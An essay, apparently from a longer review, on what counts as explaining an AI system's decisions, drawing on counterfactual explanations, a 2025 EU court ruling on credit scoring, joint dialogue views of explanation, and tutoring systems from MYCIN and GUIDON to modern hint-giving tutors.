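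The distance d is usually the sum of the changes in all the features, each divided by a typical amount of variation in that feature. Suppose the man is 43, and the program would have cleared him at 39 or with a cholesterol reading 60 points lower. If ages typically vary by 8 years and cholesterol by 40 points, the distance is 4/8 = 0.5 for the change in age and 60/40 = 1.5 for the change in cholesterol. The explanation is therefore based on age, which has the shorter distance. If the designer rules out changes to age because nobody can become younger, the explanation is based on cholesterol instead.

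Both statements are true of the program, and anyone who can run it on the altered record can check them. This is an advantage over a surrogate such as LIME, which may misrepresent the network it approximates. The formula can also include the asker's foil, since y′ could be "no disease" or "angina".

But the man who is told about his age does not learn that lower cholesterol would also have changed the result, or that the designer's choice of d determined which of the two he was told about. He also does not learn why the program gives weight to either. If he is told about cholesterol instead, he may think that lowering it would protect his heart, although the explanation concerns only the program's output.

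### Making a system explainable and explaining it

Someone has to choose y′ and d for each person who asks, even if the program is entirely open to inspection. Sovrano and colleagues therefore argue that making a system explainable is necessary for explaining it but not sufficient. They treat these as separate tasks and would leave the first to XAI and give the second to what they call "explanatory AI", which turns the available information into explanations for particular users.

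They argue mainly against the "one-size-fits-all" explanation. In a complex domain, they say, a short, simple explanation cannot contain what every user needs, and one that contains all of it buries each user's few relevant lines among thousands of others. They compare the long version to recordings from a security camera outside a bank. The camera captures hundreds of hours of excellent video, but an investigator wants only the three seconds in which a suspect walks past. Which three seconds she needs depends on whether she is looking for the robber, an accomplice or a witness. Nothing in the recordings identifies those seconds, and she may work out which ones she needs only as the investigation proceeds.

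*Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021), by the same three researchers, proposes that users make their own way through an "explanatory space" of linked information. At each step, a process p takes the explanandum D, the explanation so far Eₜ and the user's latest action iₜ, and produces the next version:

p(D, Eₜ, iₜ) = Eₜ₊₁

In one example, a father in Italy wants to remove his 14-year-old son's WhatsApp account, but an automated system refuses. The European rule sets the age of consent for such services at 16 but lets countries lower it, and Italy has chosen 14. The father might start with the refusal, then learn about the Italian rule, and then find out why it overrides the European one. Another user might stop after learning about the Italian rule.

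The researchers want the user to be both narrator and reader, partly because a program that chose the explanation would be another automated decision-maker that needs explaining. This suits the investigator, who can recognise the three seconds she needs when she sees them. It is less promising for the man with chest pain, who may not know which question would reveal his misunderstanding.

### The credit score ruling

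In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what counts as an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

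An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she needed much more: the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He added that the company should list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

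The Court of Justice instead held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The company must explain the process even if it is complex, and the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

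The Court based this standard on the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. To serve that purpose, an explanation must be both true and intelligible. The log of several hundred pages would probably fail as an explanation for the man with chest pain, and so would a clear account of a factor that the program did not use. Counterfactual explanations fit the ruling well, though the Court left the judges in Vienna to decide whether one would be enough in this case.

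### How something works and what it is for

To contest a decision, a person has to act on an explanation, and she may need more for that than an answer to the question she asked. Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, using explanations of the board game *Quarto!* rather than of a system's output. Five trained student assistants explained the game in person to people who had never played it, and the participants could ask questions. Some explanations focused on how the game works, including its pieces and rules. Others focused on what matters in play, such as goals and strategy. A third kind covered both and connected them, for instance by pointing out the tactics a rule makes possible.

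The researchers then tested 104 participants on their knowledge of the game and on whether they could choose the right answer in pictured game situations. The two one-sided kinds of explanation produced similar results. People who had heard the combined kind did no better on knowledge than the other two groups taken together, but they did better on the game situations, by a little under half a standard deviation (p = 0.030).

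Van Fraassen would count "how does it work?" and "what is it for?" as requests for different kinds of reason. The experiment suggests that someone who wants to act may need both answers and the connection between them. The doctor might need to know that the program weighs age heavily and that its designers meant it to flag patients for further tests rather than to settle a diagnosis.

The evidence is weak, though. The difference on game situations was not significant when the researchers compared all three groups separately (p = 0.087). Nor was it significant in the main comparison when they included two participants who had failed an attention check (p = 0.111). The test of game situations had only six questions, and the answers did not agree closely with one another.

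### Answers that satisfy and are false

If the person asking judges the explanation, a false one may satisfy them as well as a true one. A doctor who hears that the program flagged her patient because of his flat ST segment may find this relevant, brief and clear, and stop asking, even if the program flagged him for another reason. Sovrano and colleagues are open to this objection because they call satisfaction one of the most important measures of an explanation's quality.

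Van Fraassen can reply that a direct answer claims its reason is true, so if the tracing made no difference to the verdict, the doctor has received a false answer, even though it satisfied her. But he says people evaluate answers against the background knowledge they accept, and a patient who knows nothing about the program has no grounds for ruling out the ST segment. He does require an acceptable theory behind any explanation, but for him accepting a theory means believing only that it fits everything observable. A surrogate that matched all the program's outputs would meet that requirement even if it misdescribed everything inside the program.

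Miller also calls truth necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, but a footnote extends "truth" to whatever the explainee considers likely. The ST segment would then meet this condition if the doctor found it plausible. Grice's maxim doesn't guarantee truth either, because it requires people to say what they believe, and they can be wrong. Miller even suggests that if the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. That would make an explanation a means of persuasion, and the doctor could no longer use it to decide whether the program deserved her trust.

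Merhout and Inclezan's scheduling program shows how easily a relevant answer can go beyond what the system has established. When a user asks why a nurse called Howard does not have a certain day shift, the program searches for schedules that give it to him. There are too many to examine, so it stops when five seconds pass without a new one and uses the last one it found. It then reports that "all possible schedules" would violate a policy, although the search has not established this. The program includes a note that other schedules might violate different policies, but the note omits the possibility that one might violate none.

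The best reply to the objection is to require separately that an explanation be true of what it explains, as the Court of Justice did with the words "actually applied". The pragmatic view can accept this requirement. The doctor asked what made the program flag her patient, and a false answer does not answer that question, even if she has stopped asking it. Her question determines which of the true answers she needs, but somebody still has to examine the program to find out which answers are true. In the Austrian case, the error was obvious because the operator had refused a customer whose credit was very good according to the company's score. When a false reason agrees with the decision, the person who receives it has no such warning.

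## Explaining as a joint activity of system and user

The man with chest pain believes that normal cholesterol rules out heart disease, but nobody could tell this from his question about why the program flagged him. Somebody has to talk to him to discover it. A true and relevant answer, such as "you are over forty", would leave the belief unchanged.

Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and William Clancey built a theory of explanation around exchanges like this. Clancey had earlier tried to teach students from MYCIN's rules. According to his *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, the four formed a subgroup of DARPA's XAI programme whose job was to give AI researchers psychological models of explanation. Hoffman, Miller and Clancey (2022) write in *Psychology and AI at a Crossroads* that much of the field assumed instead that the system generates and presents an explanation,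 the user understands it, and the user's performance improves.

Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that explaining is something the system and user do together until they reach common ground. Being an explanation, they write, is "not a property of statements, visualizations, or examples". On this view, even an accurate paragraph that the program prints under its verdict is not yet an explanation.

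*Common ground* is the psychologist Herbert Clark's term for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share. Suppose the program prints "probable" for any risk above 30 per cent, and the doctor takes the word to mean more likely than not. They lack common ground about what the word means. The 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues describes how teams maintain common ground. Members remind each other of things, pass on changes someone may have missed, and watch for misunderstandings and repair them. The review applies the same demands to machines, which should signal what they are doing and adapt when a human partner is struggling.

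### Why a finished text may not be enough

The argument for this view starts from the observation that people seek explanations when something surprises them. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the reasoning that follows *abduction*. A person notices that the surprising fact would be unremarkable if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller, 2020) criticizes most accounts for treating abduction as a single inference and proposes studying it as an extended exploration.

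*Uncommon ground* similarly argues that because people generally trust household robots, a request for an explanation probably means that the robot did something its owner did not expect. Some experimental evidence supports this. Lamia Alam found that explanations from a simulated diagnosis system affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

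A surprised person doesn't always ask a question. Krause and Vossen (2020) list confusion and uncertainty as indirect triggers for an explanation, and argue that a system that waits for questions will miss many occasions to help. But a system shouldn't explain everything, because explaining something a person already understands may make her think she has misunderstood it.

People also rework the explanations they receive. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues criticise the "spoon feeding" approach for ignoring this. Borrowing terms from the psychologist Jean Piaget, they say a learner may *assimilate* new information by fitting it into what she already believes, or *accommodate* it by changing those beliefs. If the man hears that his age counted, he may assimilate this by deciding that the program flags everybody over forty and that he can ignore it. The designer of a text cannot control this.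 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that even data scientists typically did not use interpretability tools as their designers intended.

One explanation is seldom enough. A program that continues to learn may weigh a patient's age differently next year, and the doctor will then need a new explanation. Sometimes the most useful part of an explanation comes after the user has acted on a recommendation. In a talk, Clancey (2019) asked why the route-finding program on his phone could not review how much time a recommended change of route had saved, so that he would know whether to trust it next time.

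These observations make it likely that a finished text will often fail, but they do not show that it must. A program could detect surprise and respond with a well-chosen paragraph, and a reader can rework a paragraph into a correct belief as well as a mistaken one.

### A study of 73 cases

In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) examined 73 cases of explaining to find out what people do when they explain things. They were particularly interested in complex systems and technologies. Their study was archival, so they used existing records instead of staging explanations in a laboratory.

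They derived two models from the cases. The local model covers explaining why a device did something surprising, and the global model covers explaining how it works. In practice people mixed them. People explaining how a system worked often illustrated a rule with particular incidents, and people explaining an incident often generalised from it.

The study supports the claim that explaining, as people practise it, involves more than making statements. It does not show how much the learners would have understood from a well-written page. Klein and colleagues say that explaining includes determining whether the learner is satisfied, which is a weakness in their description because a satisfied learner may have understood very little.

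*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Jargon made explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand, because people assumed that the unfamiliar words filled gaps in the explanation. When participants tried to produce their own explanations, they became less impressed by poor explanations that contained jargon and judged their own ability to explain more accurately. An explainer who stops when the user looks satisfied may therefore stop too soon. Asking the user to put the reason in their own words is a better check.

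### Explaining as a social practice

A group of linguists, psychologists and computer scientists has worked out in more detail what the two parties do. They treat explaining as a *social practice*, an established but flexible pattern of joint action. They draw on the linguist Miriam Morek, who studied how children explain things at home and at school and who divides the pattern into five tasks. The participants establish that a topic matters, settle what needs explaining, set out the relevant procedures, concepts or causes, close the explanation, and return to ordinary talk.

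Explaining gives people roles that carry expectations. At some point the explainee is expected to show that she has understood, and this pressure may lead her to nod when she has not. The pressure may be lower with a machine. Iris Howley and colleagues found that students asked more questions when learning from a robot than from a human teacher.

Within this pattern, the explainer repeatedly does two things. One is *monitoring*, which means checking what the explainee understands. In an experiment by Clark and Meredyth Krych, one person instructed another in building Lego models. Pairs in which the instructor had taped the instructions, and so could not monitor the builder, made eight times as many errors as pairs who could monitor each other. Following building instructions is different from understanding a reason, so the effect may not be the same size for explanations.

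*Scaffolding* means adjusting help to what the learner can do. The term comes from work by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross on adults who helped young children with a construction task. A good helper takes over the parts that are beyond the child, leaves her the parts she can manage, and withdraws the help as she improves.

The social-practice account puts the two together in a simple formalism. Let C(t) be the explainee's understanding at time t. The explainer cannot observe C(t), so she forms an estimate of it, M(t), from what the explainee says and does. She also has a goal, G(t), which is what she wants the explainee to understand. At each moment she works with the gap between them:

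Δ(G(t), M(t))

Monitoring updates M, and scaffolding tries to reduce Δ. This goes further than personalisation, in which a system chooses a text to fit a profile of the user that it drew up beforehand. Two 43-year-old men with the same education may misunderstand the same verdict in different ways, and either man's misunderstanding may change within five minutes. But the formalism is only a sketch, and it does not specify how an explainer should infer M from a frown or a half-right answer, or how to measure Δ.

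### A conversation about the verdict

Suppose the program can converse with the man, who is 43, and engineers have confirmed by altering his record that his age made the difference to the verdict. When he asks why it flagged him, the goal G is only for him to know that his age made the difference. The program could tell him at once, but it doesn't yet have an estimate of what he finds strange, so it asks whether the result surprised him. "Yes," he says, "my cholesterol is normal." The program now has evidence of his mistaken belief, and it adds correcting that belief to G.

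The program begins with a point he can easily accept, that his cholesterol counted in his favour. It then asks what might have outweighed it. He suggests smoking, remembers that he has never smoked, and then suggests his age. He has now worked out part of the explanation himself, so the program only has to confirm that his age was decisive and add that it would have cleared him at 39 with the same readings.

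"So four years ago my heart was fine," the user says. He has mistaken a fact about the program for a fact about his heart, and a program that printed one paragraph and stopped would not have detected the mistake. The explanandum has changed from the program's verdict to the condition of his heart. The program replies that its answer changes at forty, but that arteries do not suddenly change at that age. He may have had the disease at 39, and he may not have it now.

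He then asks what use the verdict is if it can be wrong. What needs explaining has shifted again, this time to the program's purpose, which is to pick out people who need further tests. The program explains this and asks how he will describe the result to his wife. "It's not telling me I'm ill," he says. "It's telling me that a man my age with this pain should get checked." The gap is now small, so the program can stop prompting him.

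Neither the system nor the user could have listed at the start everything that needed explaining. Advocates of the social-practice account therefore call the explanandum a "moving target" and regard deciding what it is as part of explaining. The danger is that an explainer can lower the goal instead of improving the user's understanding. A program designed to keep conversations short might stop once the user feels reassured.

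The conversation would have gone just as smoothly if the engineers had been wrong about his age. The man and the program would then have reached common ground on a falsehood, and nothing in the conversation would have exposed it, because monitoring checks only what the man believes and not how the program reached its verdict. The joint view therefore needs the same added requirement as the pragmatic view, that the explanation be true of what it explains.

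### Early dialogue planners

Researchers were building programs that did some of this by about 1990. Johanna Moore, working with Swartout, developed a planner for an expert system that advised programmers on improving their code. The planner recorded the goal behind each piece of text and the strategies it had not used. If the user typed "Huh?", it could look up the goal and try another strategy, perhaps giving an example.

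Alison Cawsey's EDGE explained how electronic circuits work. Before choosing each step of its explanation, it asked the user questions and updated its model of the user's knowledge. It used that model to decide whether to include background information. Around the same time, according to the 2019 review, Ford and Brézillon were among the first to argue that explanation by intelligent systems is a form of cooperative problem solving.

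Both planners depended on hand-written strategies for narrow subjects. A language model can respond to "Huh?" on almost any subject, but it does not come with the explicit record of each sentence's purpose that Moore's planner consulted when an explanation failed.

### Textbooks

A student can learn from a geometry book why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, even if nobody monitors her understanding and the author is dead. If explaining takes two parties who adjust to each other, it seems that nobody has explained anything to her, which is hard to believe.

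One reply is that the author did adjust her explanation to a reader, but an imagined one. In the University of Georgia's *Communication scholars explain why some explanations click*, the researcher Ahmadi describes explaining as choosing what to include and emphasise, and adapting it to a particular audience. An author who has taught geometry knows where students get lost, so her book may draw on many earlier conversations. Another reply is that the student supplies the other side of the conversation herself. She asks herself why the author has drawn a line parallel to the base, notices that she can't say, and goes back a paragraph.

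Both replies seem true, but neither shows that explaining requires dialogue. Imagining a reader involves no exchange with her, and a student who monitors herself has no partner. If either counts as reaching common ground, then the man could also reach it by reading a printed note that happened to address his belief about cholesterol.

Whether a text is an explanation still depends on more than the text itself. The same page may explain the proof to this student and explain nothing to a classmate who has never heard of parallel lines. Van Fraassen had already made explanation depend on the question. On the joint view, it also depends on what the person believes when she asks, which can differ between people who ask the same question.

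### Certifying an explanation in advance

Another objection is that some people have to approve explanations before anyone receives them. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice required the company to give the customer an intelligible explanation. If something counts as an explanation only once the customer understands it, the company cannot know in advance that it will comply, and it could break the law because a customer stopped reading.

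It may help to separate the definition of a successful explanation from the features that make success likely. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) bases its account of successful explanation on the explainee's cognition and derives from it what an explanation should be like. A designer can check these requirements in advance, without observing how every user responds.

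*Beware the Rationalization Trap* takes a middle position. It holds that an explanation produces a truthful understanding of a model only if it is high-quality, complete, and either matches the user's mental model or corrects it. Engineers can test quality and completeness against the system before any patient sees the explanation, but they need patients to test whether it matches or corrects a patient's mental model.

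Mueller, Veinott and colleagues recommend that designers build "explanatory systems, not explanations" and test them with their intended users. A hospital could then certify the system instead of each explanation it produces. Regulators approve drugs in much the same way, based on trials that cannot guarantee that the next patient will recover. In a trial of the heart program, researchers might ask patients afterwards what the verdict meant and what would have changed it.

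This answers most of the objection, but no trial can show in advance that this man will understand what the program tells him tomorrow, and a law has to demand something that a company can be sure of doing. A duty to give a true and intelligible account, and to answer further questions about it, is more workable than a duty to produce understanding. That is a good reason for lawmakers to avoid a definition that requires success, but it does not show that the definition is wrong, since nobody can be sure in advance that a lesson will teach a particular pupil anything either.

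### The strong claim and the weak claim

The student with her geometry book is a counterexample to the strong claim that there is no explanation without dialogue. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues do not hold to this claim consistently. Directly after denying that explanations are statements, they write that a user must understand an explanation for it "to be effective", which implies that an explanation nobody understands is still an explanation, though an ineffective one. Much of their practical advice does not require conversation either. They recommend tutorials, comparisons and displays that users can explore alone, and their scorecard for XAI systems rates how well a system supports users' self-explanation.

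The weak claim is that dialogue usually explains better than a finished text. The student's case is consistent with this, since she might have understood sooner with a tutor. Experiments can test the claim by giving some people a conversation and others a text with the same content. If the argument from monitoring is right, the benefit should depend on the person. The man with the mistaken belief about cholesterol should gain much from a conversation, because the standard text would probably not mention his mistake. A doctor who only wants to know which factor decided the verdict should gain nothing, and would get her answer faster from one printed line.

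## Explanation in tutoring systems, judged by what the learner can do

Builders of tutoring systems early on adopted tests like asking the man with chest pain to predict the verdict on his younger brother. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, Clancey says that a medical student has learned from GUIDON, which taught from MYCIN's rules, if the student looks for the relevant data and draws appropriate conclusions in novel, difficult cases. The subject being explained here is medicine, not the program's own output.

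### Teaching from MYCIN's rules

According to *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, MYCIN's developers wrote in 1974 that people could learn a great deal just by asking the system for advice and using its explanations. The developers expected medical students to be among its regular users. But a student would have had to ask an exhaustive series of questions to uncover all of MYCIN's reasoning on a case, and MYCIN kept no record of what the student already knew.

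GUIDON, which was running by early 1979, took more of the initiative. The student acted as the consultant on a case that MYCIN had already solved. GUIDON gave her the patient's age, sex, race and laboratory reports, and she asked for whatever else she thought relevant. It compared her questions and hypotheses with MYCIN's. About 200 tutoring rules determined when it offered help, asked a question or changed the topic. Because these rules were separate from the medical ones, it took about an hour to get GUIDON to tutor students on a structural engineering problem using another program's rules.

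The problem showed in an exchange that Clancey (1986) calls pivotal in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*. When asked which organism might be causing a 34-year-old's infection, the student proposed *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, although one of MYCIN's rules links ages 15 to 55 with *Neisseria*. MYCIN had not established the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave. The student had probably suspected meningitis from partial information and thought of a likely cause, which is a sensible way to start but not how MYCIN worked.

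### What one rule leaves out

Rule 535 applies if the patient is an alcoholic, is over 17 and has bacterial meningitis, and the evidence for the organism is only circumstantial. The rule then gives evidence of 0.3 for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* and 0.2 for *E. coli*.

MYCIN processes these five conditions in the same way, but Clancey shows in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that they serve different purposes. The conditions about meningitis and bacteria contain a plan for diagnosis: establish that the patient has meningitis, find out whether it is bacterial, and only then consider particular bacteria. He calls this kind of knowledge *strategy*. To follow the plan, a student must also know how diseases and organisms are classified, which he calls *structure*. MYCIN's rules depend on such a classification but don't include even the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

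In the rule about alcoholic patients, the age condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, whereas in the rule about *Neisseria*, age is the evidence. MYCIN's notation does not distinguish these two uses, so GUIDON could not have told a student which one a rule contained.

The reason the remaining factor, alcoholism, counts as evidence is called the rule's *support*. An alcoholic may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry organisms into the lungs, and is also more susceptible to infection. Clancey wrote a program that could print this explanation, but its reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

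MYCIN also had no strategy for ordering its questions once it reached particular bacteria, because it tried the rules in the order people had entered them. In one consultation, it asked three questions about other matters between asking about alcoholism and asking about removal of the spleen, though both bear on *Diplococcus*. If a student asked why MYCIN brought up alcoholism before steroids, the true answer would be that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. That answer would faithfully explain the program's output but teach her nothing about diagnosis.

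A simpler rule shows what a student can do when she knows a rule's support, the reason behind it. MYCIN does not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently blackens the teeth. A student who knows only the rule will withhold tetracycline from every young child. A student who also knows the reason can see that blackened teeth are better than death, and will break the rule when no other drug is available. A test with only ordinary cases would not distinguish the two students.

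But a false explanation may still help a learner. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey reports that biologists have discredited this account but that it is still a useful memory aid. A student who relies on it will read the laboratory result correctly, and may go wrong only in an unusual case where the mechanism matters. Testing learners on new cases is therefore more likely to expose a false explanation than asking whether they are satisfied with it, but the error can still go undetected if the cases are not varied enough.

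### NEOMYCIN

Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new program, NEOMYCIN, to supply what the rules left out. They worked with Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher, and recorded his classes. In one class, he interrupted a student to ask whether her questions would help her "move down different diagnoses". Without mentioning any disease, he suggested a few general questions that might open up other areas.

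NEOMYCIN encodes such advice in *metarules*, which control how the program uses medical knowledge without referring to any specific piece of it. One of them is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the unusual causes in a separate classification of diseases, finds three groups of bacteria and investigates each in turn. Like a doctor, it asks whether anything has weakened the patient's defences before it asks about a low white blood cell count. When a user types WHY, it can answer in terms of the hypothesis it is testing, and it leaves out steps that only apply rules.

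Clancey and Letsinger call the program a psychological model of diagnosis, intended both to teach strategy and to interpret what students do. In effect, they changed how the program reasoned so that a true account of its reasoning would also be worth teaching. There was little evidence that students would benefit. Beckett's best student followed the procedure Beckett taught, which shows that a person can use it, but Clancey did not expect every student to find the approach useful.

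### How a tutor chooses what to say

A tutor also needs a model of the student. GUIDON used an *overlay*, which represents her knowledge as a subset of the expert program's. Suppose she says that the infection might be due to *Diplococcus*, *Pseudomonas* or *Neisseria*. Under MYCIN's rules, the patient's burns, low white cell count and hospital-acquired infection all suggest *Pseudomonas*. The last two also suggest *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which she has not mentioned. GUIDON infers that she was probably thinking of the burns, and can prompt her for the evidence that suggests the two organisms she missed.

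An overlay, which records which of the program's rules a learner has and which are missing, is simple, but it represents gaps better than mistakes. Someone who thinks that normal cholesterol rules out heart disease is missing one of the program's rules and also has an incorrect rule of their own. Other researchers therefore built models of the incorrect procedures that students follow, for instance in subtraction.

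VanLehn, in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, argues that tutors with very different internal designs behave in much the same way, which he describes as two loops. The *outer loop* runs once for each task, such as a physics problem, and chooses the next task. The *inner loop* runs once for each step the student takes within the task, and can give feedback or a hint. It can also update the student model, which the outer loop uses to choose the next task.

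One of his examples comes from Andes, a physics tutor. A Porsche starts from rest, accelerates constantly in a straight line and reaches 10 metres per second in 3 seconds. How far does it travel? A student might type a single equation:

d = (v/2) × t

Here v is the final speed and t is the time. Andes treats this step as depending on three pieces of knowledge. A car that starts from rest has an initial speed of 0. Under constant acceleration, the average speed is halfway between the initial and final speeds, so it is (0 + 10)/2 = 5 metres per second. The distance is the average speed multiplied by the time, or 5 × 3 = 15 metres. If the student types d = v × t instead, she has probably missed the rule about average speed. A tutor that recorded this could give her another problem that depends on that rule.

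Tutors differ most in how readily they help. Andes turns a correct step green and a wrong one red, but gives hints only on request. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used system when VanLehn wrote, also gives a hint after two wrong steps in a row. Sherlock, which trained people to troubleshoot aircraft electronics, gave no feedback during a task unless a step would severely damage the equipment or injure the student. It discussed the other steps afterwards.

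Hints usually become more explicit if the student remains stuck. In the Porsche problem, a tutor might start by asking whether the car was moving at 10 metres per second the whole time. If that fails, it could state the rule for average speed under constant acceleration, and finally tell her to multiply 5 by 3.

AutoTutor, developed by Arthur Graesser and his colleagues, is designed to get the explanation from the student. In one problem, a massive truck and a light car collide head-on at the same speed, and the student has to say which suffers the greater impact and why. The program compares what she types with lists of the points a good answer would contain and of likely misconceptions. If a point is missing, AutoTutor may prompt her to say more. VanLehn gives an example of a possible reply: "It's because of one of Newton's laws. I forget which one. Third, maybe?" AutoTutor can then give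 a hint or start a sentence for her to complete. It states the point itself only if neither works.

So the student produces much of the explanation that another system would deliver. Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) note that tutors of this kind were expensive to author, and that most earlier systems worked more like adaptive problem sets with feedback and hints. Generative AI has made conversational tutors much easier to build.

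### The assistance dilemma

A more explicit hint makes the next step easier but leaves the student less to work out. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called this the *assistance dilemma*. Too much help may reduce what the student learns, while too little may leave her stuck or let her practise a mistake.

VanLehn's distinction between a step and a *learning event* helps explain why telling can fail. A step happens on the screen, where the tutor can observe it, while a learning event happens in the student's mind when she constructs or applies a piece of knowledge. The last hint about the Porsche ensures that she gets the step right, but she can multiply 5 by 3 without thinking about average speed.

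A tutor can look for signs of learning in later problems. In VanLehn's idealised example, a student needs 50 seconds the first time she uses a piece of knowledge, then 25, 12, 6 and 3 seconds. If she gets every step right with hints but is just as slow on the next problem, the hints probably gave her answers and taught her little. Choosing the right amount of help is difficult because it depends on what she knows when she asks, which the tutor can only estimate.

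### What explainable AI could take from tutoring

Clancey quotes the goal of DARPA's XAI programme (2017 to 2021), which was to enable users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. In his 2019 talk, he said that the programme was creating methods that could generate explanations, and asked whether the explanations were understandable and useful. He argued that what makes a model explainable depends on what the person is doing, which the first phase of the research had not considered. In his view, explanation was "not just a module" that engineers could add to a finished system.

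Two years later, in *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, he and Hoffman compared the programme's progress with the older work on tutoring. They proposed that XAI researchers adopt methods from tutoring systems, and noted that both fields face the challenge of using AI to help people solve difficult problems. The programme already had an account of the older work in the 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues.

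In a tutor for the heart program, the outer loop would choose practice patients for the doctor, perhaps a man of 39 and then an otherwise identical man of 41. The inner loop would have her predict the program's verdict on each patient, and would give her a hint when she was wrong. The student model would record what she believed about the program as well as what she knew about hearts.

Looking back on MYCIN in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) stands by his division of knowledge into strategy, structure and support, but regrets treating MYCIN as an all-knowing expert whose knowledge students should receive. He had not considered that two parties might construct an explanation together. If he could start again, he would show medical students what MYCIN could do, then challenge them to defeat it with new clinical cases and explain why it failed. They would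 learn some medicine and also where the program was likely to be wrong, which is what a doctor who relies on such a program most needs to know.

### A patient is not a student

Most people who ask a system to justify a decision are not asking to be taught how to make it. A woman whose application for a phone contract has failed, for example, wants to know why it failed. In his work on GUIDON, Clancey distinguished teaching someone how to do a thing from explaining how it was done, because only the student has to solve similar problems alone. A tutorial would also take too long for someone who has to decide in seconds. Clancey's 2019 talk separates decisions that people must make within seconds or minutes from planning that allows days or weeks with a program.

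A tutor may also be morally justified in withholding an answer when the student will learn more by finding it. But an applicant refused a loan would rightly be furious if the lender gave her a hint instead of the reason, and in the European Union she could complain that the lender had denied her information she is legally entitled to.

This is a good reason not to make patients and applicants work for their explanations, but a weaker reason to ignore what they can do afterwards. The applicant has to decide whether to contest the refusal, and the man with chest pain whether to go for tests. If he still thinks his normal cholesterol protects him, he may not go. His doctor is more like a student, since she will use the program on hundreds of patients and must learn when to overrule it. The tutor's standard can apply to all of them if the test matches what each person has to do next. The applicant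 may only need to spot a mistake in her own data.

### A tutor that explains its hints

Cristina Conati and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia have studied a tutor that lets students ask for both kinds of explanation. Their tutor, the ACSP applet, teaches an algorithm for problems in which variables must take values that satisfy certain constraints. Suppose A and B can each be 1, 2 or 3, and A must be less than B. Then A cannot be 3 and B cannot be 1, so the algorithm removes those values and goes on to the next constraint. Students can click on a constraint to apply it, or press a button to make the program work through them all.

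*Toward XAI for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Putnam, Riegel and Conati, 2020) describes how the tutor chooses its hints, which are about how to study. Software divided 110 earlier users into two groups that behaved differently and had learned different amounts. In the group that had learned more, students rarely used the automatic button, and they paused to think after clicking on a constraint. The other group included students who often used the button and rarely clicked on constraints themselves. After each action by a new student, the tutor classifies her by which group her behaviour resembles. If it is the group that learned less, the tutor scores each possible hint by adding up the weights of the behaviour patterns behind it, and gives her the one with the highest score. If she hasn't changed what she is doing within 40 actions, the tutor repeats the advice and highlights the relevant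 part of the screen.

The assistance dilemma would predict the pattern in the earlier users, but weaker students may also press the button more because they are struggling. A comparison of two groups of 19 students gives better evidence that the advice works. The group that received hints learned the algorithm better than the group that used a version without them, and followed about 73 per cent of the hints.

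A student who receives a hint might ask why a constraint rules out a value, which is a question about the algorithm. She might also ask why the tutor told her to stop using the button, which is a question about the tutor's output, and the answer lies in the scores. Putnam and Conati (2019), in *Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, first investigated whether students wanted the second kind of answer. They added an "explain hint" button that gave no explanation but let students say which kind they would have liked. Eight of the nine participants received hints, and they responded to about half of them. In 47 per cent of these responses they wanted to know why the tutor had given the hint, in 30 per cent how it had chosen it, and in 14 per cent they wanted no explanation. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the researchers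 had told everyone to look at the "explain hint" button at least once, and only five of the eight could explain the difference between "why" and "how".

The team then built three explanations of why the student had received a hint and three of how the tutor had chosen it. They wanted the explanations to be accurate and complete without overwhelming students, but accepted that they could not fully meet all three goals, so they let students choose how much detail to open. In an exploratory study, Putnam and colleagues found that students' experience of the explanations varied with their curiosity and agreeableness.

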